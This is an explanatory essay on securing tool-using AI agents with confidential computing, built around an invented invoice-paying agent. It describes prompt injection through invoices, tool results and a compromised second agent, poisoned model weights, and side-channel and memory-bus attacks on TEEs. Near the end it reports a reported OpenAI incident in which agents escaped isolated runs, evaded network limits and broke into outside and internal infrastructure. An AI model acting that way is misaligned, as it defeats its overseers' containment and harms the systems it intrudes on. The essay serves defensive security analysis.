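# AI agents that hold secrets and use tools: how to analyse their security, and what confidential computing leaves uncovered

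## Background: model calls, agents and trusted execution environments

An AI agent is a language model that ordinary software runs in a loop, so that the model's output can trigger actions such as a database query, an email or a bank transfer. Companies give agents passwords and the ability to spend money, and mostly run them on machines they don't own. *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (Bodea, Misono et al., 2025) lists Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Cloudflare and Databricks among the firms that sell agents as a hosted service.

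Confidential computing uses hardware to keep the owner of a rented machine from seeing what a customer runs on it. The customer's program runs in a trusted execution environment (TEE), a part of a processor or a virtual machine whose memory the machine's operator cannot read or alter by software. How much this protects an agent depends on what the agent consists of.

### One model call

Suppose a clerk pastes the text of an invoice into a chat window and asks what amount is due. Software joins the question, the invoice and the developer's standing instructions into one text, the prompt. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the next steps, using OpenAI's coding agent Codex as its example. The software translates the prompt into tokens, integers that each stand for an entry in the model's vocabulary. The model produces new tokens one after another, and the software turns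 them back into text. Engineers call this process inference. Single-model inference is one request to a model and one answer back, with no tools, no lasting memory and no authority to act.

The call does not change the model, so if the clerk has a second question about the same invoice, the software has to send the invoice again. Each part of the prompt has a label that indicates how much weight it should have. In OpenAI's interface, the labels are the roles system, developer, user and assistant, in descending order of priority. But the model receives the labels and the text together as one sequence of tokens.

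If the answer is wrong, the clerk sees a wrong number on a screen, but no money moves until a person acts on it.

### What the harness adds

Now imagine that the company wants its invoices paid without the clerk. It sets up an invoice agent that reads a mailbox, looks up suppliers in a database, pays through a bank interface, remembers past invoices and asks a second agent to check suppliers. The bank interface has a limit of 50,000 euros a day. (The company is invented, and all its figures are illustrative.)

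The model in an agent still only turns tokens into tokens, and it "never runs anything on its own" (Anthropic, *How tool use works*). The harness, which is the ordinary software around the model, does everything else. It turns the model's output into commands, calls and messages, and it holds the permissions.

Say an email arrives with an invoice for 4,200 euros. The harness builds a prompt from the standing instructions, the text of the email and a list of tools, each with a name, a description and the arguments it takes. The model first outputs a structured request to run the supplier lookup with the company's name. The harness runs the query, appends the result to the prompt and calls the model again. The next output may be a request to consult the second agent, and the one after that a request to pay, with an amount and an account number. The harness handles each request the same way.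 The loop normally ends when the model outputs only a message, such as "invoice paid", with no tool requests. Bolin notes that an agent could in principle make hundreds of tool calls before then.

The model retains nothing between calls, so the harness in this design resends the history each time. The email from the first step is therefore still in the prompt several steps later, along with the database record and the second agent's reply, when the model outputs the account to pay.

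According to Anthropic, most tool use involves tools that the customer's own application runs, but a few tools, including web search and code execution, run on Anthropic's servers. Anyone analysing an agent has to check where each tool runs, because that determines whose machine handles the data.

A tool that does anything of consequence also needs a credential, which is a password, key or token that lets whoever holds it act on another system. If the bank checks only a simple token, it cannot tell the invoice agent from a thief who has copied the token. There is no settled practice for where the harness should keep its credentials. According to Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents*, the first version of the company's hosted agents kept them in the same container (an isolated bundle of running software) as the code that the model wrote. Anthropic later moved the credentials out of that container.

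The harness also manages memory. A model's context window is the maximum number of tokens, input and output combined, that it can handle in one call. When a conversation grows too long for it, Codex replaces the history with a shorter substitute. Information needed in later sessions must be stored outside the prompt, for example in a file, a database or an event log. The harness later copies parts of it back into the prompt. The invoice agent's record of past invoices is one such store, so a line written in March can appear in a prompt in June.

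Many agents reach their tools and data sources through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a widely used standard. Some pass tasks and results to one another through a second standard, the Agent-to-Agent protocol (A2A).

*When Agents Handle Secrets* (Forough, Kogias and Haddadi, 2026), a survey of confidential computing for agents, divides an agentic system into five layers: perception (all inputs, from emails to tool results), planning (the model), memory, action (the tools) and coordination (with other agents). Its definition of such a system also requires "limited or no human intervention between steps". The invoice agent has all five layers, and it meets this condition because no clerk looks at the account number.

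Prompt injection is text from an attacker that a model receives as data but follows as an instruction. For example, a hidden line in a CV might tell a recruiter's screening system to approve the candidate. Such attacks are possible because current language models enforce no security boundary between instructions and data inside a prompt, as David C explains for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*.

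### Trusted execution environments

None of this depends on whose computer the agent runs on. Confidential computing is about exactly that.

In a cloud data centre, one physical machine usually serves several customers. A program called the hypervisor splits it into virtual machines, each of which behaves like a separate computer. The hypervisor runs underneath the virtual machines, so it can ordinarily read all their memory, and so can an intruder who has taken it over. Encrypting the disk and the network traffic does not prevent this, because data must be unencrypted while the processor works on it. Data in this state is called "in use", as distinct from "at rest" or "in transit". A breach in a lower layer can undo the security of the layers above it, so the customer cannot fix the problem by adding more software of its own, and the protection has to start in the hardware.

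The usual definition of a trusted execution environment (TEE) comes from the Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry group of hardware vendors, cloud providers and software developers. *A Technical Analysis of Confidential Computing* (2022), published by the Consortium, defines a TEE as an environment that provides "a level of assurance" that unauthorised parties cannot view or change the data in use inside it, or change its code. These parties can include other programs on the host, the host's operating system and hypervisor, system administrators, the service provider, the owner of the infrastructure and anyone else with physical access to the hardware. In most designs the processor encrypts the protected memory, so a hypervisor that reads it gets only encrypted bytes. The operator can still switch the machine off or withhold computing time, and the Consortium says that current TEEs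 do not address attacks on availability.

TEEs offer only "a level of assurance", and it is weakest against physical access. The Consortium expects a TEE to resist basic physical attacks, such as listening in on the connections between chips, and excludes only long or invasive ones. Yet *What Is Confidential Computing, What It Isn't*, a practitioner's post on the blog Unmitigated Risk, describes a 2025 attack, TEE.Fail, in which researchers soldered a $1,000 device to a server's memory bus and extracted the keys that Intel's and AMD's TEEs use to prove they are genuine. The definition at the start of this section includes the words "by software" because TEEs give much stronger assurance against a prying administrator who uses only software than against one who can tamper with the hardware.

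TEEs differ in how much they enclose. Intel's SGX protects selected parts of an application, while AMD SEV-SNP and Intel TDX protect a whole virtual machine, including its operating system. This confidential virtual machine is the convenient option for an agent because existing software can run in it with little change. However, it also puts more code inside the TEE, and any of that code may have flaws. Bodea and colleagues point out that all the code in such a machine runs at equivalent privilege levels by default, so a compromised agent can access the components next to it.

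Language models run mostly on graphics processors (GPUs), which have their own memory. A standard confidential virtual machine protects the main processor's memory but leaves the GPU's memory, including model weights and results, open to the hypervisor. A confidential GPU, such as NVIDIA's H100 in its confidential mode, protects that memory too. Bodea and colleagues' system, Omega, combines a confidential virtual machine with a confidential GPU and has each verify the other before they exchange any data.

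### Remote attestation

Remote attestation lets a remote party confirm that it is dealing with a real TEE before sending any data. The hardware signs a statement of which code is running in the TEE, and the remote party checks it. Without this check, a dishonest operator could start the invoice agent in an ordinary virtual machine, tell the company that it was a confidential one and read everything.

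The statement rests on measurements. A measurement is typically a cryptographic hash of a piece of code, a short fingerprint that changes if even one byte of the code changes. Each program in a chain measures the next. Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues give an example in *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, the Internet Engineering Task Force's reference vocabulary for remote attestation. Code in read-only memory measures the program that starts the operating system, and that program measures the core of the operating system before handing control to it. The core can measure an application in the same way.

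Suppose the company keeps the agent's bank token on a server of its own and wants to release it only to the genuine agent. Fitted to this case, the procedure that the Confidential Computing Consortium gives as typical runs as follows:

1. The company's server opens a secure connection to the virtual machine and sends a challenge, a fresh random number.
2. The virtual machine hands the challenge to the trusted component in the hardware and requests evidence of its own state.
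3. That component collects the measurements and signs them together with the challenge.
4. The virtual machine sends the signed evidence back.
5. The server checks the signature, compares the measurements with a list of known-good values and looks for its own challenge in the evidence, so that a recording of an older answer fails.
6. If everything matches, the server releases the token.

In the terminology of Birkholz and colleagues, the virtual machine is the Attester, whoever carries out step 5 is the Verifier, and whoever acts on the result is the Relying Party. Here the company's server is both Verifier and Relying Party, though a company may also leave verification to an outside service. The chip's manufacturer is the Endorser. It typically issues a certificate confirming that the signing key belongs to genuine hardware it made, and it need not examine the company's code. If a company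 leaves verification to the same cloud provider it wanted to shut out, it is trusting that provider again.

The age of an attestation result also matters. In the arrangement that Birkholz and colleagues compare to a passport, the Attester gets a result from the Verifier once and can show it to several Relying Parties. In their background-check arrangement, the Relying Party forwards the evidence to the Verifier. The passport arrangement saves work, but the Relying Party sees a result based on a past state of the machine.

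If the check succeeds, the company can conclude only that a genuine processor of a known make, with known firmware, had exactly this code loaded when it signed the report. Even that assumes that the hardware works as specified, that nobody has extracted its keys and that the Verifier did its job. The report does not show that the machine is in the same state five minutes later, or that it is in the building where the provider claims to keep it; Unmitigated Risk warns against inferring either. Nor does it show that the code is any good. Forough and colleagues observe that if somebody plants a backdoor in a program before it is measured, the program will still attest correctly and run faithfully. Birkholz and colleagues distinguish trustworthiness, which is a quality of the other system, from trust, which is a choice one makes about that system and for which attestation supplies evidence.

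The list of known-good values in step 5 tends to be the hard part in practice. The company can compute the fingerprint of software it built, but for firmware it depends on what vendors publish. Unmitigated Risk reports an IDC survey in which 84% of IT leaders named validating attestation as their top obstacle to adopting the technology. A company that skips the comparison with these values learns only that some code is running in a real TEE.

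### The invoice agent in its protected machine

The invoice agent runs in a confidential virtual machine with a confidential GPU. The harness, the record of past invoices and the credentials are in the virtual machine, and the model runs on the GPU. The mailbox, the supplier database, the bank and the second agent are outside both. Forough and colleagues draw the trust boundary of a single agent in much the same place. Bodea and colleagues' running example is a similar two-agent set-up, in which a financial-compliance agent gets its documents from a second agent.

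Four credentials connect the inside to the outside:

| Credential | What its holder can do |
|---|---|
| Mailbox | Read the incoming mail, invoices included |
| Supplier database | Look up suppliers and their payment details |
| Bank interface | Make payments, up to 50,000 euros a day (illustrative) |
| Second agent | Send it suppliers to check and receive its answers |

We assume that the company built the software image itself and released the four credentials only after verifying the attestation of the virtual machine and of the GPU. An attacker who wants the company's money could try to copy the bank token out of memory, send a false invoice, change an account number in the agent's record of past invoices, or answer in the second agent's place. Which attacks on this agent would the TEE stop?

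## Set the baseline: what confidential inference protects in a single model call

A single model call is the easiest place to start, because an attacker can target only the input text, the output text and the model itself. It is also the setting for which working services and measurements exist. Any gap a TEE leaves in one call is still there when an agent makes hundreds of them.

Suppose the clerk again pastes in the invoice for 4,200 euros and asks what amount is due, but this time the model runs in a TEE on a rented server. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), by the AI security company Pattern Labs and Anthropic, sets out a reference design for this kind of service. It involves three parties that do not trust one another. The clerk's company owns the data. A second firm owns the model and doesn't want anyone to copy its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. A cloud provider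 owns the machine.

### One protected request, step by step

In the variant that protects the clerk best, the question travels like this:

1. The program in the TEE generates a pair of keys. The public key only encrypts, so anyone may have it. The private key decrypts, and it never leaves the TEE. The hardware signs an attestation document that contains the program's measurements and the public key.
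2. The clerk's software fetches this document, checks the signature and compares the measurements with its list of known-good values.
3. If they match, it encrypts the invoice and the question so that only the holder of the private key can read them, and sends them off.
4. The provider's ordinary software on the server receives the encrypted message and hands it to the TEE through one predefined channel. The program inside decrypts it.
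5. The program turns the text into tokens on the main processor, encrypts them again and sends them to the GPU. The GPU decrypts them and runs the model.
6. The answer takes the same route back, and the TEE encrypts it for the clerk's software before letting it out.

The public key has to be inside the signed document. Otherwise the provider could pass on a genuine document from a TEE, attach its own key, and read everything the clerk sends.

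Pattern Labs and Anthropic also describe a weaker variant, in which the encrypted connection ends at the provider's entry point, where the provider decrypts the prompt before forwarding it to the TEE. The server still has a TEE with a valid attestation, but the provider has had the invoice in plain text. Such a service can keep the model's weights secret, but it doesn't keep the customer's data from the provider. A buyer therefore has to ask where the prompt is decrypted.

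A third option is to keep the decryption key in a key management service, a separate system that stores keys and applies rules about their use. The service can let only a correctly attested TEE use the key. This leaves less work for the client, but anyone who can edit the rules can give themselves the key. If the service belongs to the cloud provider, the customer must again trust the provider.

Microsoft's Azure Confidential Inferencing is a deployed example of key release. In the talk *Running AI Agents Inside TEEs Without Losing Your Mind*, Mishra (2026), a product manager at the cloud software company Nutanix, says the service combines an AMD SEV-SNP confidential virtual machine with an NVIDIA H100 in confidential mode. It releases keys only if the attestation matches a policy registered in a ledger. The ledger presumably deals with the editing problem, since a quiet change to the policy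 would leave a record. Prompts arrive over Oblivious HTTP, a protocol in which a relay forwards requests it cannot read, so the service does not see the sender's network address. The service also publishes signed lists of its software components.

### Inside the GPU

The GPU is a separate device, so data has to travel between it and the main processor. On an H100 in confidential mode, the two exchange data through a staging area called a bounce buffer. The sender encrypts everything it puts there, including commands and GPU programs, and the receiver can detect any change. But the prompt and the weights end up unencrypted in the GPU's own memory, according to *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, Copik and colleagues, 2025).

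Sources disagree on whether the H100 encrypts its memory. Unmitigated Risk says the hardware encrypts it. Mishra describes the memory as firewalled, meaning that only the GPU can read it, which is consistent with what Chrapek and colleagues write. The memory is best thought of as access-restricted rather than encrypted. The distinction makes no difference against an operator limited to software, but it could matter against someone who can open up the hardware.

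Models that need more than one GPU are harder to protect. Chrapek and colleagues put the limit for a single H100 at about 30 billion parameters. H100s normally exchange data over NVLink, a fast direct connection, but the H100's confidential mode does not cover it, so the data has to go through the host instead. The next generation, the B100, encrypts both GPU memory and NVLink. Chrapek and colleagues could not measure the overhead because no cloud provider offered the B100 in confidential mode when they ran their tests.

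Some designs use a GPU with no confidential mode and reserve it for the TEE on the main processor. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that this is "not airtight" because the data travels to the GPU unencrypted.

### What the guarantee rests on

If all of this works, the operator sees only encrypted bytes on the network, on disk, in main memory and on the way to the GPU. The company also knows which program handled its invoice, and nobody in between can alter the question or the answer without the program or the company detecting it.

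Forough and colleagues name two assumptions behind such guarantees besides sound hardware and a careful verifier. The measured code must be code the customer wants to trust, and standard cryptography must be secure.

The assumption about the code takes the most work to satisfy. The program in the TEE has to decrypt the invoice to process it, so it could also log it or send a copy elsewhere. Attestation shows the company a fingerprint of the program, which is of little use unless somebody has read the source code and confirmed that the fingerprint matches it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend a reproducible build, in which anyone who compiles the same source gets the same binary. One party publishes the program, and the others build it themselves and compare the results. Without this, the company has to trust whoever did the build, and trust that nobody broke into the build server.

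Even code written in good faith can have bugs. The program has to parse whatever arrives, and a flaw in the parser might let a malformed input take over the TEE from inside. After the developers fix the flaw, an attacker who kept a copy of the old version can run it again, and it will still attest as the genuine program. Pattern Labs and Anthropic call this "bring your own vulnerable enclave" ("enclave" is another word for a TEE). A verifier therefore has to remove old versions from its list of known-good values as well as add new ones.

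Another gap is that the attestation may not show which model answered the clerk. In the reference design, the measured program is a generic loader that can run many models. It contains no weights and fetches them in encrypted form after it starts. The attestation therefore identifies only the loader, unless the loader checks the weights against a known fingerprint or signature. Mishra's reference architecture includes such a signature check, and a buyer should ask for one.

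### What it costs

Forough and colleagues report that confidential GPUs lose 4 to 8% of their throughput, measured in tokens per second. The figure comes from a fairly narrow benchmark by Chrapek and colleagues. They ran Llama2 7B, a small open model, on one H100 with 94 GB of memory, rented from Azure, and compared its throughput with that of the non-confidential version of the same machine. The loss ranged from 4.4% to 7.5%, and shrank as prompts got longer and as the GPU handled more requests at once.

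Most of the extra time goes into encrypted transfers between the processor and GPU and into starting programs on the GPU. This time stays roughly constant as the amount of useful computation grows, which explains the pattern. *EnclaveX* (2026) found the same trend on the newer H200 with Llama 3.1 8B.

Both tests used small models that fit on one GPU. Overhead could be much higher for larger set-ups. Chrapek and colleagues cite a limit of about 3 GB per second for data moving between confidential GPU machines, compared with 40 GB per second between ordinary ones. Mishra gives a range of 0 to 7% for large models in steady operation but 45 to 70% for what she calls load-heavy workloads, and advises customers to measure their own. Forough and colleagues say there is little data on models above 405 billion parameters, or on many agents sharing the same GPUs.

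A company with few requests may not need a confidential GPU. Chrapek and colleagues also ran Llama2 entirely on Intel processors inside a TEE, where it lost less than 10% of throughput and took up to 20% longer per token. For small batches of requests, the confidential GPU cost up to twice as much per token as the processor. The processor's cost advantage disappeared at around 128 simultaneous requests, or with longer prompts. An agent such as the invoice agent resends its whole history with every call, so its prompts are long and a GPU probably suits it better.

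### Physical attacks on the memory

The assumption about the hardware has held up worst. TEE.fail, a 2025 attack, extracts attestation keys with a device on the memory bus, which undermines the first of the six steps.

The attacker places the device between the processor and its memory modules and records the encrypted traffic. SC Media's report on the attack explains that Intel and AMD use a deterministic encryption mode, AES-XTS, so the same value written to the same address always gives the same encrypted bytes. The attacker cannot read the values but can see when one repeats. If the program is computing with a secret key at that moment, enough repetitions can reveal the key.

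The attack worked even with a newer AMD feature, Ciphertext Hiding, switched on. The Hacker News (2025) quotes the researchers as saying the extracted keys included, in some cases, "secret attestation keys from fully updated machines in trusted status". With such a key, an operator can forge the document in step 1 without using a TEE, by filling in the correct measurements and adding its own public key. The clerk's software checks the document in step 2, accepts it, and encrypts the invoice for the operator. The researchers also used extracted keys against NVIDIA's confidential GPUs, so that AI workloads could run unprotected while appearing protected.

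How much an attacker gains from a stolen attestation key depends on how the service handles its decryption keys. If the TEE generates a fresh key pair and never releases the private key, the stolen key can't decrypt prompts recorded earlier, because it is only used for signing. But if a key management service gives a long-lived decryption key to anything that attests correctly, an attacker could use one forged attestation document to get that key and decrypt every recorded prompt that depends on it.

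Neither Intel nor AMD intends to issue mitigations, according to SC Media, so the main defence is to restrict physical access to the hardware. SecurityWeek notes that the attack requires such access, which a technician in the data centre has but an intruder who has only taken over the hypervisor does not. Because the cloud provider has physical access to all of its servers, attestation can't protect a customer from this attack if the customer uses TEEs because it distrusts the provider as an organisation.

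Other attacks besides TEE.fail can also undermine attestation. Unmitigated Risk reports that in March 2026 researchers extracted a root key burned into Intel's Gemini Lake processors, which support the older SGX technology. Google had earlier found a weakness in how AMD processors check updates to their internal code, which allowed an attacker to load malicious code and subvert SEV-SNP. The post counts more than 50 distinct attacks on TEEs since 2017. Its author still uses the technology, and argues that most deployments are safer with it because each of these attacks is considerably harder than reading unprotected memory. That seems right, provided the customer plans for the keys to be compromised at some point, by changing secrets regularly and attesting again after every firmware update before releasing new secrets.

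### Side channels

A side channel is a way to learn a secret from the traces a computation leaves, such as its timing or pattern of memory accesses. Encrypting memory hides its contents, but not which parts a program accesses or when.

For language models, the weak point is the tokenizer, the software that turns text into tokens. It looks up pieces of the text in a large table, and the text determines which entries it reads. Anyone who can watch the lookups can work out the words.

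The TDXRay attack does this to a confidential virtual machine on Intel TDX. *OTRO* (2026), which proposes a defence, describes how it works. The attacker controls the host and builds a tracer by combining TDX's own memory-management functions with a cache side channel. The tracer can locate each memory access to within a 64-byte block. The attacker then sends the service known prompts and notes which blocks are accessed, which reveals the location of the table's entries. The table stays in place until the program restarts, so the attacker has to do this only once per run. After that, the attacker can reconstruct the text of each customer's prompt from the addresses accessed while the service processes it. TDXRay's reconstructions were more than 90% similar to the original prompts across several model families. The virtual machine was unmodified, and its memory remained encrypted throughout.

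This is more worrying than TEE.fail in one respect, because an operator can do it with software from the host, without soldering, and the operator is the party the TEE is supposed to keep out. For the clerk, step 4 may therefore protect the invoice less well than you would expect from the encryption.

*OTRO* uses a technique called oblivious memory to make the tokenizer's pattern of memory accesses independent of the text. A customer could also choose hardware that shares less. Unmitigated Risk recommends Amazon's Nitro Enclaves because each enclave gets dedicated resources. But the customer must then trust Amazon, whose hypervisor enforces the isolation.

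Answers can leak in a similar way when software turns tokens back into text. *Detokenization Leaks* (2026) reconstructs model outputs, including those of the popular agent OpenClaw, from cache traces on ordinary laptops and desktops. These machines had no TEE, so the result does not show that the attack works against one. But a wide range of applications use the same few tokenizer libraries, and a confidential virtual machine does not change how a library reads its tables.

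The invoice agent's tokenizer handles only text that goes into a prompt or comes out of the model. If the bank token never appears in either, this channel can't reveal it.

### The length and timing of answers

Encrypting a message usually leaves its length roughly unchanged, so an observer on the network can tell a long answer from a short one. Many chat services send an answer in pieces while the model is still producing it, which also exposes the size and timing of each piece. If the clerk asks only for an amount, the reply will be a few characters long, and an observer can distinguish it from the much longer reply to a request to summarise a contract.

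Forough and colleagues list timing and traffic volume among the things that remain exposed, and they treat TEEs as protecting only the confidentiality of content unless a system adds protection for metadata. A service can pad its answers to standard lengths or send them in larger batches, but this uses some extra bandwidth and adds some delay. The leak is probably tolerable for a single invoice. An agent reveals more to an observer because its tool calls also form a pattern.

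### Models that are only partly inside the TEE

Running a whole model inside a TEE was long impractical, so researchers looked for ways to protect only part of it. In these designs, an ordinary GPU does most of the arithmetic. The TEE either keeps the model's sensitive layers or disguises the data with secret random values before sending it to the GPU, whose owner sees only the disguised numbers.

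Generating fresh random values for every computation is slow, so some systems prepare a fixed set in advance and reuse it. This is an old weakness in cryptography, because random values that hide data safely once may not be safe to use again. Forough and colleagues describe a February 2026 attack by Saini, Jiang and Liu that exploits this reuse. It recovered the secrets and the weights of a LLaMA-3 model with 8 billion parameters in about six minutes, and the method extends to models with 405 billion parameters.

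The attack does not affect a service that runs the entire model on a confidential GPU. But both kinds of service can truthfully advertise that they use a TEE, so a buyer has to ask how much of the model runs inside the TEE.

### LeftoverLocals

*LeftoverLocals* (Sorensen and Khlaaf, 2024) found that some GPUs did not clear their local memory, a small and fast scratch area, between one program and the next. An attacker on the same machine could read what the previous program had left there with fewer than ten lines of code. Forough and colleagues also cite this flaw, but their account differs from the original disclosure. They say it proved that one tenant of a shared GPU could reconstruct another's entire conversation from leftovers of the KV cache, where a model stores intermediate values for the text it has already read.

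They demonstrated this on an AMD graphics card running a 7-billion-parameter model. The attacker first collected enough fragments of the weights to recognise which open model the victim was using, and downloaded a copy. After that, the attacker only needed to capture the 4 KB of numbers that entered the model's last layer. The attacker ran the last layer of the downloaded copy on those numbers and got the same word as the victim. Repeating this for each word recovered the response accurately, apart from a few missing or duplicated words. The attack read the data from local memory and did not use the KV cache.

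LeftoverLocals affected GPUs from AMD, Apple and Qualcomm, and some from Imagination. NVIDIA said that its devices were not affected. By early 2024, Apple, Qualcomm and Imagination had released fixes for at least some devices, while AMD was still investigating. None of the tests involved a TEE. The attack also depends on another tenant sharing the GPU, and an H100 in confidential mode serves only one tenant at a time, according to Mishra. LeftoverLocals is therefore not evidence against confidential inference as sold today, though it is a good reason to ask whether a GPU clears its memory between customers.

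### Refusal of service and poisoned models

TEEs are not designed to prevent denial of service, and they add a few ways for a system to fail. For example, an outage of the attestation service can stop an otherwise healthy system. Losing a single call does little damage, because the clerk notices that no answer has come and asks again or reads the invoice themselves. Operators can also return some protected programs to an older saved state, but this hardly matters for a call that keeps no state.

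A poisoned model is harder to notice. Suppose somebody tampers with the training data so that the model reads invoices correctly except those from one supplier, whose amounts it overstates. The model owner, unaware of this, encrypts the weights and publishes their fingerprint. The TEE loads these weights, every check succeeds, and the clerk gets a wrong amount over a secure connection. The warning by Forough and colleagues about backdoored programs also covers poisoned weights. Checking the fingerprint only detects weights swapped after it was published. To guard against earlier tampering, the company needs records of where the model and its fine-tuning data came from, and it needs to test the model on invoices whose correct amounts it knows.

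### What a buyer may rely on

Assume that decryption happens only inside the TEE, that the whole model runs there, and that the buyer or someone it trusts has verified both the attestation and the code. The buyer may then rely on the following:

- An operator or intruder who has only software access cannot simply read the prompt, the answer or the weights out of memory, off the disk or off the network. Reconstructing prompts through the tokenizer remains possible unless the service has a defence against it.
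- Nobody between the client and the TEE can change the prompt or the answer unnoticed.
- The program that handled the prompt is the one that the buyer approved, for as long as nobody has extracted the hardware's attestation keys. Against someone who can tamper with the server in person, the buyer should rely on the provider's physical security instead.
- For a small model on a single GPU, the loss of speed will be below 10%.

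## Map the attackers and decide which threats are new

The invoice agent has more parts to attack than the clerk's single call did, and an attacker can approach each part from several sides. Listing attacks as they come to mind makes it easy to miss some, so the analysis needs a grid. Forough and colleagues supply its two axes, which are the five layers of an agent (perception, planning, memory, action and coordination) and four kinds of attacker.

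### The four attackers

The attackers differ in what they control:

- An outsider controls no privileged software. They can supply text that the agent will read, such as an email or a web page, and watch its behaviour from outside.
- A neighbour runs a virtual machine on the same physical machine. They have no access to the hypervisor, but they can time the shared caches and the memory bus and draw conclusions about what the agent is doing.
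- The infrastructure operator controls the hypervisor, the cloud's management software and the configuration of the hardware. They can read and change unprotected memory, intercept unencrypted traffic, copy the storage and decide when the virtual machine gets to run.
- A compromised agent is another agent in the same workflow that an attacker has taken over, or that was malicious from the start. It can forge messages, put false entries into shared memory and mislead the agents that rely on it.

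Forough and colleagues list these four attackers in order of increasing strength, but that order doesn't help much in judging the risk to the invoice agent. An outsider needs only the mailbox address, while the second agent, even if compromised, has no access to the hypervisor. It is better to treat them as positions, because one person can hold several. A fraudster who emails a false invoice may also rent a virtual machine from the same provider, hoping to land on the same hardware. If they take over the second agent through an instruction hidden in one of their documents, they hold that position too.

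### The map for the invoice agent

The analyst fills in the grid by asking what each attacker could do at each layer and writing down a concrete action. "Data breach" is too vague, because nobody can check whether a given control stops it. Leaving the TEE out at this stage also helps, because an analyst who starts with the hardware in mind may skip the attacks it is supposed to stop and never check whether it stops them.

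For the invoice agent on an ordinary rented machine, the map might look like this:

| Layer | Outsider | Neighbour | Infrastructure operator | Compromised second agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | Emails an invoice with a hidden instruction or a false account number | Infers words of an invoice from cache timing | Reads invoices in memory or changes the account number in them | Hides an instruction in its report on a supplier |
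| Planning | Steers the model away from its standing instructions | Works out which model is running | Copies the weights or loads a different model | Supplies false reasons to trust a supplier |
| Memory | Gets false payment details stored in March and used in June | Reads data that the GPU has not cleared | Copies the record of past invoices or restores an older version | Gets a false account number into the record |
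| Action | Gets the agent to pay them with its own valid token | Infers from timing when the agent makes payments | Copies the bank token and uses it | Talks the invoice agent into a payment |
| Coordination | Plants a forged document where the second agent will read it | Infers when the agents consult each other | Reads, delays or alters their messages | Approves a fraudulent supplier |

An attacker can divert a payment by sending an agent an invoice with a false account number. The invoice need not contain any instruction, because the model reads it correctly and still sends the money to the wrong account. Human clerks fall for the same fraud. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers at Google, NVIDIA and several universities, points out more generally that false data can reach a tool's arguments even if the agent follows no outside instructions. A defence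 that only looks for hidden commands will miss such data.

The grid also has no column for incidents without an outside attacker. The same position paper discusses one that occurred during internal training and evaluation at OpenAI, in which agents ran with some of their safeguards switched off. Agents in runs that were supposed to be isolated communicated through a shared service for downloading software packages, and they used the same service to get around limits on their network access. They broke into the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and gained administrator access to an OpenAI research cluster.

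The invoice agent's version of this would probably be more mundane, such as a misplaced decimal point that turns 4,200 euros into 42,000, which is still within the bank's daily limit. The position paper covers such cases by assuming nothing about how the model behaves. Applying this to the map means asking, for every cell in the action row, whether the harness would let the request through if the model produced it for no reason.

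### What the TEE changes

Moving the agent into its confidential virtual machine with a confidential GPU changes the operator's column most. The bank token, the prompts, the weights and the working copy of the invoice record are then in memory that the operator's software can't read. Forough and colleagues call the operator the primary adversary that confidential computing is designed to defeat.

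Even in this column, the operator can use every attack that a single protected call leaves open, from refusing to run the machine to the tokenizer and memory-bus attacks. They can also restore an older copy of the stored record (a rollback) unless further software tracks versions.

The TEE gives partial protection against a neighbouring tenant. It isolates memory better than an ordinary virtual machine does, but the tenants may still share the processor's caches and buses. A GPU that serves one tenant at a time prevents the neighbour from reading the leftover data.

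The outsider's column barely changes, because the company wants email to come in. The harness passes the fraudster's message to the model inside the TEE, and if the model then requests a payment to the fraudster, the TEE protects that request from tampering by the operator. Forough and colleagues list "unsafe but faithfully executed plans" among the things confidential computing does not prevent.

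Whether attestation and authenticated messages protect against a compromised agent depends on how the attacker compromised it. Attestation can reveal that the attacker replaced the second agent's software, and authenticated messages stop an impostor from answering in its place. But if the attacker gives the genuine software a forged document, the second agent still passes attestation and approves the fraudulent supplier over a secure connection.

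Supporters of the technology sometimes claim more. In January 2026 the US standards body NIST asked for public comments on agent security. The Confidential Computing Consortium's *CCC response to NIST-2025-0035* lists tool poisoning among the threats specific to agents and claims that running tool servers in attested TEEs prevents it. This is true if "poisoning" means swapping the server's code or configuration. But a genuine database tool can also return a record containing a malicious instruction, in which case attestation succeeds and the instruction still reaches the model.

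### Are agents different from other cloud services?

Most of the threats on the map need defences other than the TEE. It matters which of them are new, because an old threat usually has a defence that people have tested for years.

Sources disagree about how new the threats from agents are. *Parallax* (2026) says the difference between an agent and a language model that only produces text is "not one of degree but of kind", because an agent can act on the world. That is true, but payroll software has also acted on the world for decades, so this does not show that agents differ from other software. *From Thinker to Society* (2026) treats one of the main threats, the confused deputy, as a classical problem that agents' direct control of tools "significantly" amplifies. In *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations*, Riggs, Hamin and colleagues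 (2026) report wide agreement among people who answered NIST's request that agents bring novel threats, and that existing security principles remain relevant but need adapting.

In their survey, Forough and colleagues make the most specific case that agents face new threats. They compare agents with microservices, the small single-purpose programs that call one another to make up many cloud applications. Both hold credentials, run in containers and need protection from the operator. But they argue that agents differ in four ways: the data an agent reads can steer what it does, its authority is expressed in natural language, it accumulates state, and delegation does not reliably preserve the user's intent.

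### Data can steer control

The model's output determines what an agent does next, whereas a microservice follows fixed code. Text in an invoice can therefore redirect the agent without breaking any password check. Forough and colleagues say that this attack, called prompt injection, has "no meaningful analog" in traditional microservices.

That claim is too strong, because SQL injection is nearly 30 years old and works on a similar principle. SQL is the language programs use to send commands to a database. Suppose an ordinary program looks up a supplier by pasting the name from an invoice into an SQL command. A fraudster writes a name that contains a quotation mark, which ends the name early, and adds a command of their own after it. The database then runs that command too.

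The analogy does not extend to the fix, as David C argued for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025. Programmers can prevent SQL injection with a parameterised query, in which the program sends the database a command with an empty slot and sends the supplier's name separately. The database treats whatever fills the slot as a value, so no name can become a command.

This works because the database has a parser, which applies fixed rules about what counts as a command. A language model has no parser that separates instructions from data in its input. Developers can mark the invoice as data, and training can make the model less likely to follow instructions inside those marks, but nothing enforces the distinction. David C thinks it "very possible" that nobody will ever fully mitigate prompt injection the way parameterised queries mitigate SQL injection. He calls it dangerous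 to compare the two attacks because doing so can undermine the defences developers choose.

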